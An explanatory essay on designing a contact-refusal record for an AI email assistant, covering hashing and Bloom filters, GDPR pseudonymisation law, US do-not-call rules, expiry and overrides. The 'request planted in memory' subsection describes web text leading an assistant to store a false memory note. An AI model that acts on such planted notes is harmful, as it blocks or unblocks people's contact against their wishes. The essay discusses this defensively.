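Brokers have to write each detail in a standard form before they hash it, because a stray capital letter would change the resulting code. They convert names to lower case and remove spaces and hyphens, so "Juan Pablo" becomes "juanpablo". They keep only the last ten digits of phone numbers. For the list with dates of birth, they hash the first name, last name, date and ZIP code separately, join the four codes in that order and hash the result again.

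CalPrivacy tells the public that hashing is "a form of encryption" and that DROP never stores or shares raw data. These statements are too reassuring, because encryption relies on a secret key and the hashing steps in the technical documentation don't include one. Any broker with the list of hashed phone numbers could recover the originals in seconds.

The list with dates of birth can reveal those dates to brokers even though it is hashed. When someone objected that DROP might not need dates of birth, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix A* that they help to identify a unique person and that brokers receive only hashed data. But a broker that already has someone's name and ZIP code can hash them with every date in the past century, about 36,500 in all, in a fraction of a second. If the person is on the list, the broker learns their date of birth. California prohibits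 this use of the list, so people in DROP rely more on the law and on brokers' honesty than on the hashing.

### Adding a secret key

A *keyed hash* mixes a secret key into the calculation. In a common version, HMAC, the service computes

code = HMAC(*k*, Ravi's address),

where *k* is the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. A thief who copies the list but not the key can't test a guess, because the thief can't compute the code that Ravi's address would produce.

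The service has to control the key because it computes these codes for the send-time check, but Dana and Ravi don't need the key. The service should keep it in a separate system that computes codes on request, limits how many it computes and never releases the key. An employee who can use that system could still find out whether Ravi is on the list, so the key protects him better from outsiders than from the company.

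If a thief gets both the list and the key, they can again recover the phone numbers in seconds. The company can't recompute the list with a new key because it threw the addresses away. But it can hash every existing code again with a second key, then hash each recipient's address with both keys in turn before sending a message. This protects the list against later thefts, but not copies already stolen.

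The code also makes the record hard for Dana to read, though she has a good claim to read any record that restricts her. The service can mostly solve this by running the check on her contacts and showing "asked you to stop, 3 March" beside Ravi's name. If she has deleted him from her contacts, she may learn of the block only when her assistant next tries to write to him.

### One code for Dana and Ravi together

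A record of Ravi's address alone would block every user of the service unless it also named Dana. The service can instead hash the two identifiers together:

code = HMAC(*k*, Dana's account + Ravi's address).

When Dana's assistant emails Ravi, the service computes this code, finds it on the list and blocks the message. When his sister's assistant emails him, her account produces a different code and the message goes through. (The service has to put a separator between the two identifiers. Otherwise "ann" followed by "abel" would give the same code as "anna" followed by "bel".)

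If Ravi wants to block the whole service, the service can add a second entry with the word "everyone" in place of Dana's account, and compute both codes before each message. The scope then no longer needs its own field. The service can include the channel in the hash in the same way, which leaves only one code and a date in the record.

The list no longer shows how many people have refused Dana, or that two users have annoyed the same person. Even a thief with the key would need a long time to decode the whole list. For a service with 100 million users, trying every user with every North American phone number would take about 20 years at a billion attempts a second. But the thief could try every number with Dana's account alone in seconds.

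This makes the service's bookkeeping harder. When Dana closes her account, the service can't look up all of her entries, because nothing marks them as hers. It would have to give each entry an expiry date, or label the entries with her account and lose some of the privacy.

### Bloom filters

A million of these codes, at 32 bytes each, take up 32 megabytes. A company's servers can easily store that, but it is inconvenient if every user's phone has to store a copy. A *Bloom filter* is a smaller substitute that sometimes gives a false match.

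The record could be a row of 10 million bits, all initially set to 0, which occupies 1.25 megabytes. For each entry, the program uses hashing to pick seven positions and sets them to 1. To check a message, it works out the seven positions for that sender and recipient. If any is still 0, the pair isn't on the list. If all seven are 1, the pair is probably on it, but other entries may have set those bits by chance.

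After a million entries, the share of bits set to 1 is about

1 − e^(−7,000,000/10,000,000) ≈ 0.503.

The filter never misses a pair on the list, but the program wrongly blocks a permitted message if all seven of the message's positions are 1. The probability of this is about 0.503⁷, or 0.8 percent, which is roughly one pair in 120. With 20 million bits and 14 positions, the rate falls to about one in 15,000.

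A false match rate of 0.8 percent is more of a nuisance than it sounds, because the same pair always gets the same positions. If Dana and her dentist happened to be a false match, the service would block every email between them. It should look up each match in the full list before it blocks anything, and use the filter only to clear the other messages quickly. The service also can't remove Ravi by resetting his seven bits to 0, because other people's entries may share them. It has to rebuild the filter from the full list.

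False matches give some privacy. Suppose the filter held a million plain phone numbers and a thief tested all 6.4 billion possible numbers. The thief would get about 52 million false matches and a million real ones, so only about one match in 53 would be genuine. This protects Ravi little if the thief already suspects he is on the list, because a number that isn't there has less than a 1 percent chance of matching. Keyed codes would prevent such tests, but a phone that runs the check by itself would need the key, and its owner might extract it.

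### Comparing two lists in private

A shared key doesn't suit a registry that many companies use. More than 650 brokers would need DROP's key to hash their own records, and with that many holders the key would probably leak. *Private set intersection* lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

Suppose Dana's assistant company wants to email Ravi and Mina, and a public registry holds refusals from Ravi and Tom. Both sides use an agreed hash to turn each address into a number, which gives 4 for Ravi, 9 for Mina and 6 for Tom. The company secretly chooses the power 3, and the registry secretly chooses 5. Each time either side raises a number to its power, it divides the result by 23 and keeps only the remainder.

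| Entry | Starting number | After its owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi, on the company's list | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Mina, on the company's list | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Ravi, on the registry's list | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Tom, on the registry's list | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The company sends 18 and 16 to the registry, which raises them to the power 5 and returns 3 and 6 in the same order. The registry also sends 12 and 2, which the company raises to the power 3, getting 3 and 8. Since 3 appears in both results, the company learns that Ravi is on the registry. It can't tell who the 8 stands for, and the registry learns only that the company asked about two people. The method works because the powers can be applied in either order, so (*x*³)⁵ and (*x*⁵)³ are both *x*¹⁵. Anyone could break this example by trying all the powers, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an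 equivalent calculation on elliptic curves.

A dishonest company could still put invented numbers on its list to find out which ones are registered. But it needs the registry's help to check each guess, so the registry can limit how many the company submits. Nobody can limit brokers' guesses once they have downloaded a plain hashed list.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reviewed the wider family of these techniques in September 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's summary of the report, they can help organisations share less data, but they are complex, costly and hard to scale, and can't guarantee protection on their own. An assistant company that keeps its own list of refusals has no second party to hide it from, so a keyed hash is enough.

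### Whether a hashed identifier is personal data

If a code no longer counted as personal data, the GDPR wouldn't apply to it and neither Dana nor Ravi could demand its erasure. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

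According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that such pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient. It also held that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when it collects the data, so the SRB had to judge that duty from its own position, not Deloitte's.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft on which public comments closed on 30 October, applies the judgment in detail. It treats identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows different treatment. A suppression list is meant to do this, since the service uses Ravi's code to block messages to him and not to other people. The service would find it very hard to argue that the code is anonymous in its hands, whether or not it uses a key.

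A mail carrier that runs the check on the service's instructions is in the same position, because the draft judges a processor by what its controller can do. An independent organisation that receives the keyed codes without the key might hold anonymous data, but it couldn't use them to recognise Ravi. If the key leaked, the codes could become personal data for that organisation. A contract forbidding the organisation from identifying people would help, but the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition. Its draft also lists easily reversed pseudonyms among the obvious cases of data that isn't anonymous, and an unkeyed hash of a phone number fits that description.

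The guidance on pseudonymisation is less settled. Before the judgment, the EDPB's view was that data remains personal if additional information could link it to someone, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) shows that the board was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines after the judgment. Participants at the event asked for advice on managing keys, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

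As Lewis Silkin point out, the Council's proposed Article 25a follows the judgment. It would still treat coded data as personal for a controller and its processors. In the United States, FTC staff reject any claim that hashing makes an identifier anonymous, though their post is not a binding rule.

An assistant company should therefore expect data protection law to cover its list of refusals however it encodes them. Hashing is still worthwhile because it limits what a thief or a curious employee can learn. A company that relies on legitimate interests can also cite it as a safeguard.

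### One person with several addresses

A service can't use any of these methods to learn that an email address, a phone number and a social media account all belong to Ravi. Hashing makes the problem slightly worse, because someone reading plain text might guess that two similar usernames belong to one person, but their hashes look unrelated. Gmail ignores dots in the first part of an address, so two spellings can reach the same inbox, but DROP's rules keep the dots, so the two spellings produce different hashes.

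The software company Transcend warns brokers that DROP's rows are "hashed identifiers, not people", and leaves brokers to work out which matches belong to the same person. A broker that holds emails for some people and phone numbers for others has to download both lists. DROP can cover both emails and phone numbers because people enter all their details themselves, but Ravi only replied to an email.

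Dana's assistant may have a contact card with Ravi's email address, phone number and username. When he refuses contact, the service could compute a separate code for each, if his request covers every channel, and then discard the originals. If the codes aren't linked, a leak wouldn't reveal which accounts belong together. But the card may be out of date, or the number may be a family phone that his sister also answers, in which case the block would also stop Dana's messages to her. And if Ravi gets a new number, the service can't connect it to the old codes unless someone identifies it as his.

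## How long the record should last and who may lift it

Suppose the service keeps only Ravi's address and the date of his request, 3 March 2026. Its software could still be blocking Dana's emails to him in 2046. By then Ravi might have a new address or work beside Dana, and she might have stopped using the assistant years before. If the record expires too early, the emails start again, but if it lasts too long, it restricts Dana and holds data about both of them for no purpose.

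### How long refusals last today

In the United States, how long a request to stop telemarketing calls lasts depends on whom the person told. Under the rules in *Delivery restrictions*, from the online federal regulations (eCFR), a request to one company lasts five years, while a number on the national do-not-call registry is protected indefinitely. In Britain, the ICO treats a person's most recent wishes about marketing as decisive and sets no date when they expire.

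| Refusal | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-call request to one US company | Five years from the request | The term runs out |
| Number on the US national registry | Indefinitely | The person cancels, or the administrator removes a number that has passed to someone else |
| Opt-out from fax advertising in the US | No set term | The person later gives the sender express permission |
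| Objection to direct marketing in the UK | No set term | The person withdraws it or later agrees to marketing |

California requires businesses to keep records of privacy requests as evidence for at least 24 months, but this rule doesn't make a request lapse.

American companies had to honour a request not to be called for ten years until the FCC (2003) cut the term to five. Its main reason was that phone numbers change hands, so an old list fills with numbers whose new holders never made a request. Some companies wanted an even shorter term, but the FCC thought this would make people repeat their requests more often without making the lists much more accurate. Anyone who found it tiresome to ask each company every five years could join the new national registry.

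The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2005) applied the shorter, five-year term to old requests as well. Biggerstaff, a petitioner, had argued that people who asked under the ten-year rule should get their ten years. The phone companies SBC and MCI disagreed, and the FCC sided with them because having two terms would confuse consumers and burden telemarketers. Companies could therefore drop anyone whose request was at least five years old.

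Registrations on the national list were also due to expire after five years. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), the agency feared this would harm consumers and promised in 2007 not to drop any numbers. Congress ended the expiry in February 2008, four months before the first registrations would have lapsed, so nobody had to register again. The registry had 258.5 million active registrations at the end of September 2025.

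Every month, the registry's contractor checks data on disconnected and reassigned numbers, and removes a number only if neither the name nor the address on the new account matches the old one. This keeps people registered when they take their number to another phone company. It also leaves some numbers on the registry after they change hands, for example if Ravi gives his old number to a sister who lives with him. The FTC believes that ending the five-year limit has not made the registry less accurate, though it doesn't give an error rate.

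### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the FCC nearly considered abolishing the five-year rule. Its draft proposal included a question about whether companies still needed their own do-not-call lists, given the national registry and other protections. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025) reports that the FCC removed the question before the vote at Commissioner Gomez's request.

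Consumer advocates had defended the lists in the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter to FCC Chairman Carr* (2025), arguing that a company's own list is the only way for people outside the national registry to enforce a request to stop. They added that the FTC's separate telemarketing rule doesn't cover some sellers, such as insurers. Without company lists, someone in Ravi's position would have to refuse calls from nearly all telemarketers to stop calls from one.

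In September 2026, the FCC changed what some refusals cover but kept the five-year term. The changes apply to robocalls and robotexts, which use an autodialer or, for calls, an artificial or recorded voice. Since 25 November, a caller may treat an opt-out from an informational message, such as a payment reminder, as applying only to that category, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). An opt-out from a marketing message still covers all of that caller's marketing robocalls and robotexts.

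Callers may also require people to opt out by an automated method, such as pressing a key, replying with one of seven standard words or using a designated website. National Law Review's *Clock Starts on FCC TCPA Revocation Order* (2026) lists further ideas on which the FCC is taking comments, including giving callers seven business days instead of ten to act on a request, and letting them limit an opt-out to one category only if they also offer a single way to refuse everything.

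### Numbers that change hands

The FCC's argument for a five-year term depends on how quickly numbers change hands, and the agency cited no figure for this when it made the change. The effect is easy to calculate for any assumed rate. If a share *r* of numbers passes to somebody new each year, the share still with the original person after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

If 5 percent of phone numbers changed owners every year, 77 percent of the people whose requests expired after five years would still have the same number. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent would. The rate would have to reach about 13 percent before most expiring entries belonged to someone new. At any lower rate, a five-year limit mainly removes protection from people who asked for it and can still receive the calls.

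The FCC (2018) later dealt with the problem more directly by ordering a single database of reassigned numbers. A caller can check whether a number may have passed to someone else since a given date. The database is meant to stop a business with Ravi's permission from calling whoever has his number now, but an assistant company could also use it to retire an old refusal. The company could make this check even if it stores only a keyed hash of the number, because it has the plain number when Dana's assistant tries to send a text, and the date is in its record.

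The harm to a number's new holder also depends on whom the record blocks. A block on Dana alone harms the new holder only if Dana wants to text that person too. A service-wide block stops messages from every user's assistant, and the new holder may never learn why. The FCC's concern is therefore a strong reason to keep checking service-wide blocks, but a weak reason to end a block between two people.

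The database doesn't cover email, where a similar problem can arise. If Ravi used a shared work address to refuse Dana's offer, the block would still apply to the next person to do his job.

### When a record should expire

A service could keep the record permanently, end it after a fixed term, require Ravi to renew it, or tie it to his address and Dana's account. These rules give different results if Ravi's or Dana's circumstances change.

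| Rule | Ravi changes his number | Dana closes her account | They become colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The old number stays blocked and the new one is open | The service holds data about a former user for ever | The block stays until Ravi lifts it |
| Five-year term | The old number stays blocked until the term ends | The record may outlast the account by almost five years | The block may end at an awkward time or have ended already |
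| Renewal by Ravi | He can add the new number when he renews | He may go on renewing a useless block | He can let it lapse |
| Tied to his number and her account | The block ends when someone else gets the number | The block ends with the account | The block stays until Ravi lifts it |

Under all four rules, Ravi would have to give the service his new number himself, or refuse again if Dana's assistant found it.

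The argument for a permanent record is that "please stop" has no end date, and Ravi shouldn't have to repeat it every few years. But the service would accumulate records that no longer protect anyone, which is hard to reconcile with storage limitation. A fixed term limits this build-up and the damage from a leak, but the block ends without any sign that Ravi has changed his mind. Unless he noted the date, he would find out only when Dana emailed him again, and he may have no way to check before then. In 2003, for example, the FCC declined to make telemarketers offer a way to check that they had recorded a request, partly because of the cost to small businesses.

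Renewal would keep the list current, but it is difficult to ask people to renew without bothering them. The ICO doesn't let an organisation contact someone who has objected to marketing to ask whether they have changed their mind. At most, the organisation may add a minor reminder to a message it is sending for another reason, such as an annual statement. American telemarketers likewise may not call people on the national registry to ask for permission to call. If Ravi uses the same assistant company as Dana, the company could list his refusals in his own settings. Otherwise he would have to remember to renew them himself.

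Tying the record to his number and her account is more sensible, because the record then ends when it can no longer be of use. The company can do this without labelling each entry as Dana's. It could create a random value for her account and include it in the data it hashes for each of her entries. Once the company deletes that value, her old codes can't match any message. Keeping the value and her login address for a few months after she left would make it less convenient for her to clear refusals by opening a new account.

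If Dana moves to a different assistant company, the old one shouldn't pass on Ravi's refusal without his permission. Under the rules in eCFR, a telemarketer needs a person's express permission to forward their request to an unrelated company. This rule suits Ravi's case because he may not want a second company to have his details, even for his own protection.

The difficulty with colleagues is smaller than it looks. If Ravi joins Dana's firm, he will probably get a work address that isn't on the list, though a block on every channel might still cover it. Under American telemarketing rules, a do-not-call request stands even if the person keeps doing business with the company. Similarly, working with Dana doesn't mean Ravi wants to hear her offer again. If he emails her about a shared project, the service could let her assistant reply in that thread and continue to block everything else.

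A record that covers only Dana and Ravi should therefore have no fixed term by default. The service would end the block if Ravi's number passed to someone else, or a few months after Dana closed her account. Until then, Ravi could lift it at any time.

### How Ravi can change his mind

The recipient is the obvious person to lift a block, but the service needs a rule for what counts as lifting it. The ICO accepts a specific withdrawal of the objection or a later agreement to receive marketing, but not a later failure to opt out. So if one of Dana's emails reached Ravi despite the block and he ignored it, she couldn't treat his silence as permission to send another.

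Under American rules, a company that relies on someone's permission to call a number on the national registry needs a signed, written agreement that names the company and gives the number it may call. An electronic signature is enough. This is much stricter than Twilio's procedure, which accepts a sender's statement of where the consent came from. A signed agreement would be too much to require before friends can email each other, but the service could reasonably require a message from Ravi's own address and read it directly instead of accepting Dana's description.

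The service should email Ravi immediately after his refusal rather than whenever Dana claims that he has changed his mind, because she could use those later emails to pester him. The ICO allows one message confirming an opt-out and explaining how to reverse it, provided the person doesn't have to do anything for the opt-out to take effect. Ravi could keep the link from that message and use it even years later.

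The service also needs a rule for conflicting statements. Bird goes by when people made the statements, not when it received them. If a business uploads a consent that predates a refusal already on record, Bird reports that it has not applied the consent and returns the refusal, which still holds.

This rule handles delays and badly synchronised software well, but a sender can defeat it by putting a false date on a consent. Even a genuine later consent may not mean what the sender claims. In 2003 the FCC considered whether a phone customer's permission to use account data for marketing should override an earlier request not to call. New York's consumer protection board suggested that the later statement should prevail if the customer had actively given permission. The FCC rejected this, partly because phone companies could time their requests for permission so that a customer's consent would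 cancel an earlier refusal. Dana could similarly include a line about future contact in the terms of an unrelated form. A later statement should therefore lift Ravi's block only if he was clearly talking about hearing from her.

### When the record is wrong or gets in the way

If Ravi can't or won't lift a block, Dana may still have a good reason to get around it. With a *user override*, she would send one message on her own responsibility and leave the record in place. With an *appeal*, she would ask the service to review the record and correct or narrow it. A *notice* would only tell her that the block exists, for example when the service rejects an email, so that she could fix the problem some other way.

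Telephone companies already have to offer a form of appeal. Under the rules in eCFR, a provider that uses software to block calls it considers unwanted must publish a contact point for complaints about errors, and it can't charge the caller for this help. In disputes over caller ID information, it must also give a status update within 24 hours. Because Ravi's block depends on his own request, while those blocks usually depend on a software prediction about the caller, whoever reviews an appeal should check whether he made the request and what it covers, not whether Dana's email seems harmless.

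#### A forged request

Someone who wanted to separate Dana from Ravi could email her assistant a "please stop" in his name. If an organisation has reasonable doubts about who is objecting, the ICO lets it ask for more information, but only as much as it needs to act on the objection. An assistant company could first check whether the email carried a valid signature from Ravi's mail provider. This would expose a crude forgery, but not an email that someone else sent from his mailbox.

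The confirmation message would help, because it would reach the real Ravi and give him a way to undo the block. Notifying Dana would help nearly as much, because if Ravi was friendly yesterday, she may find the refusal odd and ring him. Letting her override the block would be risky here, since she could call any refusal a forgery. In an appeal, the service could compare the record with the original email and remove the entry if the two didn't match.

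#### "Not now"

Ravi may write "not now" and mean this week, this year or never. An assistant that condenses his reply can make it sound firmer than it was. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which users made claims in one session and researchers tested the agent in another. The agent's notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agent relied less on the claims.

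American rules for robotexts used to judge unclear replies by how a reasonable person would understand them. A company that specifies its own opt-out method no longer has to apply that test. One commenter had told the FCC that some people deliberately used ambiguous phrases that software would miss, so that they could sue. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft published before the vote, reports that other companies complained about the cost of processing free-form replies by hand. That cost is a poor excuse for an AI assistant to ignore an unclear reply, since it can read ordinary language and probably wrote the email that Ravi was answering.

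The assistant could ask Ravi once whether he means for now or for good. The rules for robotexts in force in July 2026 allowed a similar question in a confirmation text, and if the person didn't answer, the sender had to stop all texts that needed consent. If Ravi didn't answer, it would likewise make sense for the block to stay in place indefinitely, unless he had named a date, in which case it could end then. Dana should get a notice with his exact words, because she may know what "after the move" means. An appeal would usually be excessive. An override would be reasonable if the date had passed and the service had failed to end the block.

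#### A request planted in memory

Text in a web page or document can lead an assistant to save a false note, such as that Dana's accountant doesn't want to hear from her. The note may then affect later sessions in which the assistant never sees the original page. Lin and colleagues argue that a memory system should authenticate the source of what it saves and record where each entry came from.

For refusals, this means a note in memory should never be enough to create a binding block. The service should require a message from the person concerned and keep a reference to it. It should be equally strict about lifting a block, because a planted note that Ravi now welcomes emails would harm him more than a false refusal would harm Dana.

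If Dana can see the note and its source, she can delete it without an appeal or an override. The company might also restore her assistant's whole memory to an earlier state, which would erase any genuine refusals the assistant had noted since then. An opt-out record kept outside the assistant's memory would survive this, which is another reason to keep it there.

#### A legal notice

Suppose Ravi is Dana's tenant and she has to give him notice of a rent increase by Friday. Electricity companies raised a similar concern with the FCC, fearing that one opt-out would stop messages they were legally required to send. The FCC answered that an opt-out from one category of informational message need not affect the others.

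An appeal would probably take too long for Dana. She should be able to override the block for a notice that she has read and approved, and the service should record that she did. Most importantly, the service must tell her immediately if it blocks the email. Otherwise, she might believe that she had given notice and miss the deadline, when she could have sent a letter instead. Email may not be a valid way to serve the notice, and the service shouldn't suggest that an override makes it valid.

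#### Parents who share custody

Dana and Ravi might be separated parents, and Ravi might reply "stop" after Dana's assistant has sent him nine messages about the summer holidays. He would presumably still want to know if their daughter were ill. In the FCC's proceedings, the American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62 percent of respondents worried that a broad opt-out rule would make their bank stop all messages, including fraud alerts. The survey deserves some caution because the association was arguing for a narrower rule, but the worry is understandable.

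Limiting refusals to categories helps only if people agree on the categories. National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule, Permits Exclusive Opt-Out Methods* (2026) points out that the FCC didn't define the term in its order, which left callers to set boundaries they could defend. With an unlimited override, Dana could label every complaint about Ravi as a message about their daughter. An appeal would make the company's support staff judge a family dispute without the facts or training to do so.

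Ravi could instead set the exceptions himself, such as illness and changes to collection times, and Dana could see them in a notice. For anything else, she could write to him without the assistant. He may have been objecting mainly to the stream of automated messages. If so, this would give him what he wanted and keep the parents in touch. A court order that forbade contact or specified how they must communicate would take priority over any setting.

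#### An emergency

Emergencies justify the quickest exception. American rules don't require consent for emergency robocalls, defined as calls "made necessary in any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers". American call-blocking rules also forbid phone companies to block calls to 911 and require them to make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency centres through.

If Ravi's father collapsed at Dana's house, Dana couldn't wait for an appeal. The service should let her override the block at once, then review the message afterwards if Ravi complained. The American definition is too loose, because someone selling smoke alarms could claim to be protecting health and safety. The override would be harder to abuse if it covered only one message and the assistant couldn't use it on its own initiative. The service should also warn Dana that Ravi may not read an email in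 time. She would do better to ring him herself, which a block on her assistant wouldn't prevent.
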